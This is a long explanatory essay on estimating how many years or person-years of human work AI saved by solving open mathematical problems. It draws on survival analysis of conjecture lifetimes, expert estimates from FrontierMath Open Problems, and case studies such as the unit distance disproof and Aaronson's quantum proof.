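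Most of the work of finding a short proof goes into ideas that never appear in it. Suppose there are 200 plausible approaches, only one works, and each takes two weeks to test. On average a person will test about 100 before finding the right one, which takes nearly four years, but the proof contains only the work of the last two weeks. An estimate of effort based on the proof's length therefore tends to be too low.

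Litt has the impression that such examples are historically rare, though he suspects that more will soon turn up. He suggests that they exist because people may fix on a poor approach or a false belief about the answer, or because the solution may need ideas from a field they don't know. Both explanations fit the unit distance problem. A reader with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory can follow the mathematicians' version of that disproof in only a few pages.

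### Failed attempts leave few records

Journals rarely publish failed attempts, so the published literature leaves out much of the effort spent on a problem. Estimates based on it are too low for this reason as well. Tsimerman's attempt on the unit distance problem is public because OpenAI's result gave him a reason to describe it. We don't know how many other people tried something similar and never mentioned it.

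Missing records of failed attempts also lead researchers to repeat them. If an approach takes three months to rule out and twelve people try it independently over several decades, they spend three person-years on one dead end. A published note after the first attempt could have saved most of that time. The repeated failures still count towards research effort, because without the AI, people would presumably have kept repeating them.

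Patent courts face the same shortage of evidence. Mandel's *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008) explains that other people's failures can be strong evidence that an invention was not obvious, if those people were highly skilled, worked on the same problem and had enough time and resources. But only 12% of the reported cases over an 18-month period included any evidence of earlier failure by others, and only some of that evidence met all the conditions. Patent holders have money at stake and lawyers to search for such evidence, while mathematicians have little reason to document a dead end.

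### Fame and misdirected effort

With no record of the work, people may judge past effort by a problem's fame. A standard reference book calls the unit distance problem "possibly the best known" problem in combinatorial geometry, yet none of the nine mathematicians in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* describes a long attempt of their own. Gowers had thought about it "a small amount". Victor Wang had heard lectures on it more than ten years earlier and had not thought much about it since. Several of the nine were included for their knowledge of number theory, so the group doesn't represent the people most likely to have tried. Still, thousands of mathematicians can know a problem while very few work on it in a given year, so using fame to measure attention raises estimates of past effort.

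The opposite mistake, which prompted Bloom's April list, is to assume that nobody has seriously tried a problem. A stubborn specialist may have spent ten years on even an obscure one. How well known a problem is can't replace information about who worked on it and for how long.

When a conjecture is false, even an accurate total of the work done on it would need to be divided between attempts to prove it and searches for a counterexample. The illustrative figures for the unit distance problem gave 160 person-years of work since 1946. If nine-tenths of that went into trying to prove the conjecture, only 16 person-years went into looking for a counterexample. Suppose each person-year of searching has the same chance of success. If finding a counterexample took 53 person-years on average, 160 person-years of searching would fail only about 5% of the time. A search of 16 person-years would fail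 equally often if the average were just over five. So the long failure would be strong evidence against an average of ten person-years if all 160 had gone into searching, but weak evidence if only 16 had.

Counting failed proofs as failed searches for a counterexample therefore makes the counterexample look harder to find than it was. The two kinds of effort shouldn't be separated too strictly, though, since a failed proof sometimes shows where a counterexample could be. The distinction also matters much less for estimating calendar delay. If mathematicians had gone on believing Erdős, they would have kept putting most of their effort into proofs, and the counterexample would still have taken a long time to find.

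### After publication, nobody can run the test

Before May 2026, someone could have tested Wood's claim by assembling a team with the same expertise and asking it to look for a counterexample. Nobody can do that now, because people with that expertise have read the solution or heard what it was. Recruiting mathematicians who missed the news would be a different test, since they would probably be further from the field.

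Even a very small leak about the answer can spoil such a test. Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and wrongly thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening considering that mathematicians might soon have nothing left to do. The next morning he was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, even though he still knew nothing about the method, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. If learning whether a conjecture is true or false can change an expert's judgement that much, a test group could not be told even that.

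Publishing a solution removes the best way to correct the other errors, though it doesn't itself push estimates in either direction. Later human successes, such as the disproof of the sum-product conjecture, are a poor substitute, and assuming that independent work would have been as fast pushes estimates down. An AI company could avoid some of this by collecting estimates from outside experts, or paying a team to work on the problem, before it announces a solution.

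### Humans might have taken another route

A long AI proof can make a problem look harder than it was for people. In the unit distance disproof, OpenAI's model used several primes and had to balance how many it used against other quantities. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that one prime was enough, and the nine mathematicians call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". The model also used a family of number fields built from extensions of degree 3, although degree 2 turned out to be simpler. People searching on their own might have made these simpler choices from the start, or made worse ones and given up.

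Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared AI accounts of work on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI texts emphasized connections between fields more, by 0.86 standard deviations, while the human papers focused more on explaining methods and raising further questions. This is weak evidence about how the solutions were found, because Ding measured how people and AI systems present their work, and a text can leave out most of the search. It still suggests that the human solution might have looked quite different from the AI one.

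The effort behind some human solutions is also hard to define because they came out of a larger programme. Litt says that many people in his field work on programmes rather than single problems. Andrew Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem by proving much of a conjecture about elliptic curves that number theorists wanted for many other reasons. An estimate of the effort could count all the work that made this possible, or only the final years. The first gives a far larger number, and neither is clearly wrong. An AI proof that bypasses the theory saves the time needed for one theorem, but it doesn't provide the other results the programme would have produced.

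An estimate based on the length of the AI's proof can be too high if a short human argument exists that the AI missed, and too low if the AI found a shortcut that people would never have tried.

### Which tools may the humans use?

The last difficulty is that the humans in the comparison keep changing, because they now use AI themselves. Even the nine mathematicians thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for one of their bounds. That help was minor, but suggesting the right number fields would be a major contribution.

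Bloom's four conditions for a human solution can be used to work out the difference. In the earlier illustration, where the average wait was 100 years, one in 20 people seeking a counterexample explored other number fields, and one in ten of that group knew enough to finish. Better tools mostly affect these two chances. The changes below are guesses, meant only to show how the answer would change.

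| Tools allowed | Assumed change | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, but libraries, search engines and ordinary software | none | 100 years |
| AI tools of 2024, held fixed | one in five explorers can finish, because a chatbot helps them find and understand the theorems | 50 years |
| AI assistants of early 2026, held fixed | one in five of those seeking a counterexample explores number fields, and half of them can finish | 5 years |
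| Models able to solve the problem themselves | someone only has to ask | hours or days once someone asks |

The row without AI comes closest to measuring what the AI added to human mathematics, but it becomes more artificial every year because we have to imagine mathematicians working for decades without tools they already have. The 2024 row is a reasonable compromise for most problems solved in 2026, because chatbots of that time seldom completed a research argument. The row with the assistants of early 2026 measures how much one AI system added for people who already had another. That is useful for comparing models, but the estimate will be small even for a great theorem if several companies have systems at about the same level.

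The tools need to be "held fixed" in the second and third rows. If they kept improving as they did in reality, the wait would end when a public model could solve the problem and somebody asked it to. The estimate would then measure one AI company's lead over the others, which might be a few months, rather than human ability. When one AI result depends on another, removing AI also removes the result it built on.

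The number of person-years a problem needs also depends on the tools researchers have. If an assistant doubles the speed of research, a problem that needs ten person-years without it needs five with it. Assuming better tools therefore lowers estimates of both calendar delay and research effort, so two estimates are comparable only if they assume the same tools.

Patent law has never settled the equivalent question. Mandel points out that courts compare an invention with what a person of "ordinary skill" would have found obvious, but define that level of skill only vaguely. In a field that combines medicine, nanotechnology and several other sciences, the few qualified people may be so capable that most advances would be obvious to them if they considered the problem. Many of those advances still wouldn't happen, because there are too few such people to work on everything. Similarly, almost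 any problem that AI has solved so far might look easy for a team of nine excellent mathematicians with the best assistants of 2026, but they could work on only a few of the hundreds that OpenAI's model solved.

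## Estimating from how long problems stay open

If we know how long similar problems stayed open, we can estimate how much longer a problem would have lasted without AI. This estimate relies on the dates on which people posed and solved earlier problems, which don't change when an expert reads a proof and revises their view of its difficulty. The method is called survival analysis. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment, and we can use it in the same way to estimate how long conjectures stay open before someone solves them.

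### Survival curves and censored observations

A survival curve gives the share of problems still unsolved at each age. Open problems make the curve harder to draw because we know only how long each one has lasted so far. Statisticians call such observations censored.

In an imaginary set of five problems, mathematicians solved A after 10 years, C after 40 and E after 90, while B is still open after 25 years and D after 60. The three solved problems took 47 years on average, but that figure leaves out the two open ones. Counting B and D as solved today gives an average of 45 years, which is no better.

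The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each problem for as long as we have information about it. At each age when a solution occurs, we divide the number of solutions by the number of problems still under observation. This is the estimated hazard at that age, and *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) shows that it is the value that makes the data most probable. We then multiply together the shares that survive each step:

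| Age | What happens | Under observation | Share surviving this step | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | someone solves A | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 25 | B drops out, still open | 4 | all | 80% |
| 40 | someone solves C | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 60 | D drops out, still open | 2 | all | 53% |
| 90 | someone solves E | 1 | none | 0% |

The curve doesn't fall below half until age 90, whereas the median for the solved problems alone is 40. The curve's final drop to zero means very little, because E was the only problem left by then. The right-hand end of a survival curve usually depends on a few cases.

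The calculation is simpler if we assume that the hazard rate is the same at every age. The five problems were open for a total of 225 years and three were solved, a rate of one per 75 years, so the average wait is 75 years.

### The AI Impacts study

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, applied the Kaplan–Meier method to real conjectures. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when people posed and solved them, and updated the list in 2020. An exponential with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the resulting Kaplan–Meier curve. The fit omits the curve's last point, at 750 years, where it drops to zero as in the toy example, because the spreadsheet could not fit an exponential to a zero.

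A half-life of 117 years means that half of the problems remain after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and so on. If S(t) is the share still open at age t,

S(t) = 2^(−t/117) = e^(−ht), with h = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059

so the hazard rate h is about 0.6% a year. The mean wait is 1/h, or about 169 years. It is longer than the half-life because some problems last for centuries and pull up the average. Over a decade, mathematicians would solve 1 − 2^(−10/117) of the open problems, or about 6%.

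An earlier study got a higher rate from similar data. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) found usable dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. Its best simple model has a hazard rate of 1% a year, which implies a mean wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 10% of open problems per decade instead of 6%. The two studies' rates differ by a factor of 1.7 even though both use Wikipedia, and famous conjectures may not be the right comparison.

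### Under a constant hazard rate, age doesn't matter

The exponential model has an odd consequence. The chance that a problem lasts another s years, given that it has already lasted t, is

S(t + s) / S(t) = 2^(−s/117) = S(s)

and t has dropped out. A conjecture posed last week, the unit distance conjecture at 80 and the Riemann hypothesis at 167 would all have had an average of 169 years to go. Radioactive atoms behave in this way, as *The Lindy effect* (2012) points out. People don't, because an older person can expect fewer further years.

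The model gives the same calendar delay however long a problem has been open. Even if the model is right, then, AI didn't necessarily save 80 years by solving a problem that had been open for 80 years.

It is easy to make the mistake of counting years that have already passed. A *New Scientist* article used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. That problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In response, Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%, which matches what a rate of 1% a year gives for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and the same rate gives a chance of only about 11% for the remaining 12. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

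### When some problems are harder than others

Most people would expect a problem that has been open for 80 years to be harder than a new one. The exponential model doesn't account for this because it gives every problem the same hazard rate.

Suppose instead that half of 100 problems have a 2% chance of being solved each year and half have a 0.2% chance. After 80 years, about 10 of the easier problems and 43 of the harder ones remain. The average hazard rate among open problems has fallen from 1.1% to about 0.5% a year because most of the easier problems have been solved, not because any problem has become harder. A problem that is still open is therefore probably one of the harder ones.

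The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general version of this argument in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Ord shows that it arises even when the hazard rate is constant, provided that we are uncertain how large the rate is, although people often think it requires a rate that falls with age.

A more realistic model lets the hazard rate vary smoothly between problems. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with a "shape" that controls the spread. A high shape means that problems are nearly alike, and a low one means that they differ a lot. With a shape of 2, the share of problems still open at age t is

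S(t) = (b / (b + t))²

where b is a number of years we can choose. To keep the median at 117 years, as in the AI Impacts fit, b must be about 282. The mean remaining wait at age t then works out as b + t. It is 282 years for a new problem and 362 for one that has lasted 80 years, so each further year without a solution adds a year to the expected wait.

The table compares this with the exponential model and with a gamma distribution of shape 1, in which problems differ even more. All three have the same median for a new problem.

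| Model | Chance of a solution within 10 years (new / age 80) | Median further wait (new / age 80) | Mean further wait (new / age 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hazard rate for every problem | 5.8% / 5.8% | 117 / 117 years | 169 / 169 years |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 6.7% / 5.3% | 117 / 150 years | 282 / 362 years |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 7.9% / 4.8% | 117 / 197 years | infinite / infinite |

All the models give an 80-year-old problem about a 5% or 6% chance of being solved in the next decade. Their estimates of the mean remaining time are very different, because the mean depends on the few problems that would last a thousand years or more, and no list has data on those. A claim such as "humans would have needed 362 more years on average" therefore mostly reflects the choice of curve. The chance of a solution within ten or twenty years is much safer to report.

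Hisano and Sornette tried four families of curves and found no significant difference in how well they fitted, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The best-fitting versions of three of them imply mean waits of about 72, 100 and 137 years, and the fourth has no finite mean.

One could also choose the shape by judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on when human-level AI might arrive, does this for a closely related model. It uses the AI Impacts data to estimate that a conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, though it considers conjectures its least informative comparison for AI. The shape determines how far a long run of failures lowers such a chance. Starting from 1 in 100, fifty failed years lower the chance to 1 in 150 if the report's equivalent of the shape is 1, but only to 1 in 105 if it is 10. The report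 considers the second change too small and favours values between 0.5 and 1. Mathematical problems probably vary in difficulty at least as much as technologies do, so the last row of the table may be closer to the truth than the first.

### Which conjectures people remember

All these estimates rest on conjectures that somebody thought worth recording, and Bergal describes several ways in which this could distort them.

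People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Suppose mathematicians have solved 60 of 100 conjectures from 150 years ago. If Wikipedia lists all 60 but only half of the 40 open ones, 25% of the listed conjectures are open instead of 40%, and the estimated half-life drops from about 113 years to 75. People may also be more likely to remember very recent solutions, though Bergal thinks this matters only because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has probably changed.

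The other main bias makes waits look too long. A conjecture that stays open for a long time often becomes famous, while one proved within two years seldom gets a name or an encyclopedia article. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this in their data, which seem to be missing many conjectures with waits between a few years and a few decades. They tried to reduce the bias by dropping every wait shorter than 20 years.

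Nobody has measured how large these biases are, so we don't know whether they cancel. Bergal adds that the last hundred years contain few data points. For a typical open problem, rather than a famous one, the omission of quickly solved problems is probably the largest bias. A lemma that a graduate student leaves open at the end of a paper surely has a half-life shorter than 117 years if anyone cares about it, but it may never be settled if nobody does.

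### Attention changes over time

AI Impacts treats a year in the nineteenth century like a year in the twenty-first, although there are now far more mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, and concluded that this growth "essentially hides the true distribution" of how long conjectures stay open.

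If attention to a problem also grew by 2% a year, it would rise about fivefold over 80 years, and all the work done in that time would equal only 40 years of work at the final level. The 80 years without a solution would then be weaker evidence of difficulty than they look, and the hazard rate today would be higher than the long-run average. Coefficient Giving's report discusses whether to count attempts by calendar year or by researcher-year in AI research, where the two can give quite different forecasts.

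But growth in the number of mathematicians needn't mean more attention per problem. If each mathematician keeps posing conjectures at the same rate, the supply of new problems grows as fast as the number of mathematicians. Attention to a particular problem depends more on whether it is in fashion, whether a new method has just appeared and whether somebody has put it on a popular website. A survival curve averages over these factors, so it can't show whether a particular problem was about to get more attention when AI solved it.

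### AI doesn't solve a random selection of problems

The problems AI has solved are almost certainly not a fair sample of all open problems, so an average for all open problems can't be assumed to apply to them. People choose which problems to give to an AI, and the AI succeeds on some kinds much more often than others.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists sequences of whole numbers and facts about them. With up to $50 of computing per conjecture, the best model resolved 30%. The people who assembled the conjectures deliberately left out famous ones, and Adamczewski believes that most had received little attention. By contrast, the success rate was 3% on the 68 Erdős problems that *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected in advance for interest and difficulty.

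In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to a large preprint site between March 1 and August 20, 2026, and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI. These papers dealt with 717 named open problems and, by their authors' descriptions, fully resolved 510 of them. Combinatorics had by far the most problems. Only 329 of the 717 came with a date; 92 of those were from before 2000 and 36 were from 2026. Many of the problems people solve with AI are thus very young, so a survival curve for famous old conjectures is of little use for them.

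The dates also need checking. The oldest entry in the survey's table of resolved problems is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which was posed in 1913 and which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. A reader who relied on the table would think the problem stayed open for 113 years until AI solved it, but it was open for only 35.

If AI tends to solve the problems that people would also find easier, the average wait for all open problems overstates the calendar delay. In the earlier mixed group of 100 problems, 10 easier and 43 harder ones remain open after 80 years. If AI solves half of the easier ones and one in 20 of the harder ones, the average hazard rate among the problems it solves is about 1.5% a year, nearly three times the rate for the whole open group. The mean wait for humans to solve them would have been about 185 years, compared with 415 for all the open problems.

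The bias could also run the other way. The unit distance problem needed a combination of skills that few people had, and an AI with broad knowledge may do best on such problems. Humans would have taken a long time to solve them, even though AI could. Both effects probably occur, and no data show which is larger for the results of 2026.

### Newer data on conjecture lifetimes

More recent collections exist, but none replaces the AI Impacts curve. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The first four were open for 60, 78, 8 and 24 years. Because the list contains only solved problems, it has the same flaw as the 47-year average in the toy example.

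*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (2023) provides a more useful collection of 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022, along with predictions that can be checked over time. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a solution in the coming year at 1/(n + 2) for a problem that has been open for n years. That is about 14% for a problem open for 5 years and 1.2% for one open for 80. The rule predicts, with 90% confidence, 6 to 16 solutions within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. A constant 0.6% chance per problem per year would give only about four solutions within three years and twelve within ten.

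The three years ended around the time AI began to solve such problems. Pagel counted about three human solutions a year before 2026 among the famous problems on Wikipedia's list, which would give about nine in three years. This seems to favor Laplace's rule, but the full list is longer than the 206 conjectures, so presumably fewer of those 206 were solved. A careful count could still show which of the two models fits better.

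The ten-year test will no longer measure how long problems stay open before humans solve them. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) assembled 110 recently solved problems and checked what the solvers disclosed about AI. An AI system is credited with the key mathematics in 55 cases, humans with AI assistance are credited in 36, and only 19 solutions disclose no AI involvement. A survival curve computed from solution dates in 2026 would mostly measure how quickly AI companies worked through the list.

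The natural fix is to treat a problem that AI solved as a censored observation: we know how long it stayed open, but not how much longer humans would have needed to solve it. However, the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that humans would have solved the censored problems at the same rate as those still open. This is reasonable when problems are censored because the study ended, but not if AI solves the easier problems first, because the harder ones left would make human mathematicians look slower than they were. The best data for a human baseline therefore end in about 2025, and there will be no new data of that kind.

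### What a problem's age can support

The time a problem has been open can give a weak starting estimate of how many more calendar years humans would have needed to solve it. For a well-known conjecture about which we know nothing else, it is reasonable to assume a roughly 5% to 10% chance of a human solution per decade, with the lower end more suitable for older problems. Even if we knew that a problem had exactly a 0.6% chance of being solved in any year it remained open, the wait would have a 90% chance of falling between nine years and five centuries.

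Almost any specific knowledge about a problem should outweigh this starting estimate. For the unit distance conjecture, the gamma models give a median further wait of 150 to 200 years, but several decades is a better guess because Tsimerman had already tried a related construction and the necessary theorems existed. The starting estimate is still useful as a check on experts who read a proof and then think humans were about to find it. At 0.6% a year, humans would have solved only about 3% of problems within the following five years, so an expert who makes this claim about most of AI's results needs good evidence that those problems were unusual.

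Research effort can't be estimated from a problem's age, because neglect and many failed attempts can produce the same wait. A mean wait of 169 years comes to 1.7 person-years of work if researchers spend 0.01 person-years on the problem each year, but to 1,690 if they spend 10. Adding up the ages of hundreds of solved problems doesn't help, because the total still doesn't measure how much attention the problems received.

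*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that mathematicians value a result more the longer its problem stayed open, and that a problem's history includes the number of failed attempts. Databases usually record a problem's date but not the attempts to solve it. Adamczewski tried to make up for this missing data on the integer-sequence conjectures by counting citations of each sequence, but found that for 47% of the conjectures the encyclopedia's entry listed no links or references. A citation also shows only that somebody used the sequence, not that they tried to prove the conjecture.

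## Asking mathematicians for estimates

One way to estimate how long humans would have needed to solve a problem is to ask a specialist. Specialists know things that a problem's age and citations don't show, such as who has worked on it, where they got stuck and which ideas nobody has tried. The timing of the question matters a lot. If we ask before a solution exists, hindsight can't distort the estimate, but the specialist has to guess what a solution would involve. Once there is a solution, the specialist can see what it involved but may underestimate how hard it was to find.

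### Estimates from before the solution

Epoch AI collected estimates in advance for FrontierMath: Open Problems, its set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. The set began in January 2026 with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July. Epoch AI pays mathematicians to contribute problems that at least two professionals have tried and failed to solve. Each contributor supplies the checking program and fills in a survey. An editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, then reviews the problems.

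Contributors rate how significant a solution would be, how many mathematicians have made a serious attempt, and how long an expert would need. Epoch AI defines the last as the time the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. For the first 14 problems, the time estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the number of people who had seriously tried ranged from 2–4 to 50–100.

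The contributors generally stressed that their time estimates might be "no better than noise", but the estimates still seem good enough to tell the shortest problems from the longest. Even if every estimate were wrong by a factor of five, a problem rated at four weeks would need at most 20 weeks, and one rated at three years would need at least 31 weeks. Errors of that size could easily put problems in the middle of the range in the wrong order.

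The survey question most nearly asks how long a well-chosen team would need if it started today, so the answers don't measure research effort or calendar delay. The contributor also has to guess who belongs on that team. Someone asked about the unit distance problem in 2025 would probably have pictured a geometer, not a specialist in class field towers.

### The hypergraph problem

The first of these problems that AI solved came from Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with groups of those points. We can choose some of the groups and count the points that lie in exactly one of them. The problem is to find the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to some group and this count never exceeds n, whichever groups we choose.

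With three points a, b and c and the groups {a, b} and {b, c}, either group alone gives a count of two. Both together also give two, because b lies in both groups and is not counted. So for n = 2 the answer is at least 3. Brian and Larson had a general construction for every n, and in a 2019 paper they conjectured that a better one exists. The task was to beat their construction by a constant factor. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they could not do this at the time or in several later attempts.

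An archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* preserves Brian's answers to the survey:

- about 10 mathematicians were highly familiar with the problem;
- 5–10 had made a serious attempt;
- an expert would need 1–3 months;
- the problem was 95–99% likely to be solvable as stated;
- a solution would be moderately interesting, and a standard specialty journal would publish it.

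In March 2026, Barreto and Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then gave the problem to other models, four times each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved it twice each. Three other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed every time.

The solution confirmed that the problem was solvable, and Brian planned to write it up for publication, as he had predicted. The solution also went further than the task required. According to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a computer-checked version of the construction, the new lower bound and the upper bound from Brian and Larson together give a sharp formula for how the answer grows with n.

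Nobody can confirm the estimate of 1–3 months in the same way, because no expert spent that time on the problem. Brian's reaction is some evidence for it. He had already wondered whether the AI's approach might be possible, "but it seemed hard to work out". If an expert already had the right idea and only needed to work it out, a few months of full-time effort sounds plausible.

However, the number of earlier failed attempts could suggest that Brian's estimate was too low, depending on how long the attempts lasted. Suppose that two months of work give an even chance of success and that each month of work is equally likely to succeed. If five people had each worked on the problem for a month, there would be about an 18% chance that all of them failed. With ten people, the chance falls to 3%. If each attempt lasted only a week, the chances are 67% and 45%, so the failures would not be surprising.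 Brian knew about at least some of the failures when he made his estimate and presumably allowed for them, but nobody seems to have recorded how long the attempts lasted.

To turn his estimate into a calendar delay, we need to know how much time specialists would have spent on the problem. If together they had spent one month a year on it, they would have had an even chance of solving it within about two years. At one week a year, reaching an even chance would have taken almost nine years.

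On July 31 Epoch AI removed the problem from the set because, "in hindsight", it did not meet the minimum bar for significance. Epoch says the problem fell short regardless of what the AI's solution looked like. That is believable, because the lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one dated from 2019. Still, the decision shows that a rating made in advance protects against hindsight only if nobody revises it afterwards.

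### Which problems AI has solved since

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of significance, and Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, counts the solutions in each as of autumn 2026:

| Tier | What the tier means | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | at least two independent teams have worked on the problem, but it is not a priority for any large research programme | 6 of 22 |
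| Solid result | a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved such a problem | 2 of 18 |
| Major advance | the typical number theorist, say, would take note of a solution in number theory | 1 of 6 |
| Breakthrough | the typical mathematician in any field would want to know | 1 of 3 |

That makes ten of the 49 problems solved. AI alone solved five, and humans working with AI solved the other five, including the major advance and the breakthrough. The total should now be at least eleven, because one of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and OpenAI announced a counterexample on December 4.

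The count was much lower on July 31, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) credited AI with three solutions. Part of the increase comes from a change in the labels. Until September 16, Epoch credited AI only with problems it had solved on its own, and credited humans with the rest. Epoch then added a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously.

It is often hard to decide which label a solution should get. One problem asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form a particular group called M23. A team solved it in August using AI, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch first credited the humans. Another problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch provisionally credited AI, although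 the announcement named three humans as well as Claude. The table may also undercount solved major advances. Epoch rated the M23 problem a major advance in January, but He counts only one solved problem in that tier and gives the committee-election problem as an example. If M23 still belongs in the tier, the count should be two of six.

So far, AI, with or without human help, has solved 20% of the problems in the lower two tiers and 22% of the more significant ones in the upper two. These numbers are small, and the top tier has so few problems that a single solution changes its rate by 33 percentage points. Epoch guesses that 10% to 40% of all the problems have no solution, in which case the ten solved so far are between 23% and 34% of the solvable ones.

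### Do the time estimates predict which problems fall?

The tiers measure significance, not difficulty. A better test would sort the problems by the contributors' time estimates and check whether AI solved those with short estimates first, but He's tally doesn't sort them that way. AI solved the hypergraph problem first, and its estimate of 1–3 months was near the short end of the range. We would expect this if the estimates are informative, but it is only one case.

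Ten solutions would be enough to detect only a strong relationship. Suppose we split the 49 problems into those with shorter and longer estimates. If the estimates were pure noise, eight or more of the ten solved problems would come from the shorter half about 3% of the time, and seven or more about 13% of the time. We would therefore need at least eight from the shorter half to have fairly good evidence that the estimates are informative.

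Some contributors' written comments may be more informative than their numbers. Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2* describes a number theory problem, which is to find an explicit list of generators and relations for a certain infinite group. The contributor explains there that the last major work on such questions dates from the 1980s and that the main difficulty is probably a messy answer. The contributor adds that the problem might suit an AI because it should require no major new concepts. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2*, the contributor, David Roe, got a solution from Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and a full proof followed.

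Litt made a similar judgement about M23 in January, in the Epoch AI interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. He thought it was probably a hard problem, but was sure it would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its mathematics budget on it. The problem lacked attention, and it was solved seven months after the interview.

Experts had also called a problem about committee elections important shortly before it was solved. In these elections, voters approve or disapprove of each candidate. A committee is in the "core" if no group of voters could use its fair share of the seats to elect candidates whom all its members would prefer. In December 2025, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, called it "a major open problem" whether such a committee always exists. They were judging the problem's importance, so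 we can't infer from the word "major" how many years they expected a solution to take. By the following autumn, humans working with AI had found an election with no committee in the core.

These cases all come from the solved problems, so they can't show that such comments predict anything. Contributors may have called just as many of the unsolved ones messy or neglected. Even if the time estimates put the problems in the right order, every one could be too short by a factor of ten. We can learn something about the order from AI solutions but almost nothing about the actual times, because we can only measure those when humans work on the problems.

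An estimate also depends on the resources the imagined expert has. Nechita guesses in *New Hadamard matrices* that finding the matrix of order 668 took some combination of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing and software that let the model keep improving its attempts. Most mathematicians have nothing like Anthropic's models and computers. On a problem like this, estimates for an expert with a laptop and one with a data centre could differ by years, even if both have the same ideas.

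### Estimates from after the solution

Wood made her estimate about an assembled team after a famous problem was solved. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made one about a much smaller piece of work. *The QMA Singularity* (2025) describes a proof about quantum computing that Aaronson wrote with Freek Witteveen. They had a large table of numbers that depended on a parameter θ, and they had to show that its largest eigenvalue could not stay extraordinarily close to 1 for long as θ changed.

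Aaronson asked GPT-5 Thinking, which gave a wrong answer after five minutes. He told it why the answer was wrong, and within half an hour of such exchanges it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. This sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue gets close to 1. It is also a rational function of limited degree, which restricts how it can behave as θ changes. Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check that this worked.

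Aaronson was "pretty sure" that the two of them could have solved this step in a week or two by trying ideas and searching the literature. His estimate is credible because the step was small, and they were both in the middle of the project and knew how fast they usually worked. The full proof took them about a week with the AI's help, so by his estimate it would have taken two or three weeks without it. They were already working on the problem, so the calendar delay would have been about the same as the working time. This is seldom true of an old conjecture, because time can also pass before someone takes an interest in it.

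But the estimate applies only to Aaronson and Witteveen. Several readers of Aaronson's post recognised the sum as a standard tool from the study of random matrices, so a specialist in that field might have suggested it at once. Another reader proposed a different function, which Aaronson thought would simplify the argument and solve one of the paper's open problems. Aaronson later added that the AI's suggestion "should have" been obvious, and would have been if he and Witteveen had known more or asked experts. Without AI, they could therefore have needed two weeks or just one conversation with the right colleague.

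Gowers's experience gives a different kind of evidence, because he worked on his problems before the AI did. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro solved two problems on which Gowers had already spent considerable time, each on its first attempt. If he had spent three weeks on one of them without solving it, he would have needed more than three weeks, however obvious the solution looks now. The time he spent is therefore a lower bound on the time he would have needed, a censored observation like the age of an open problem.

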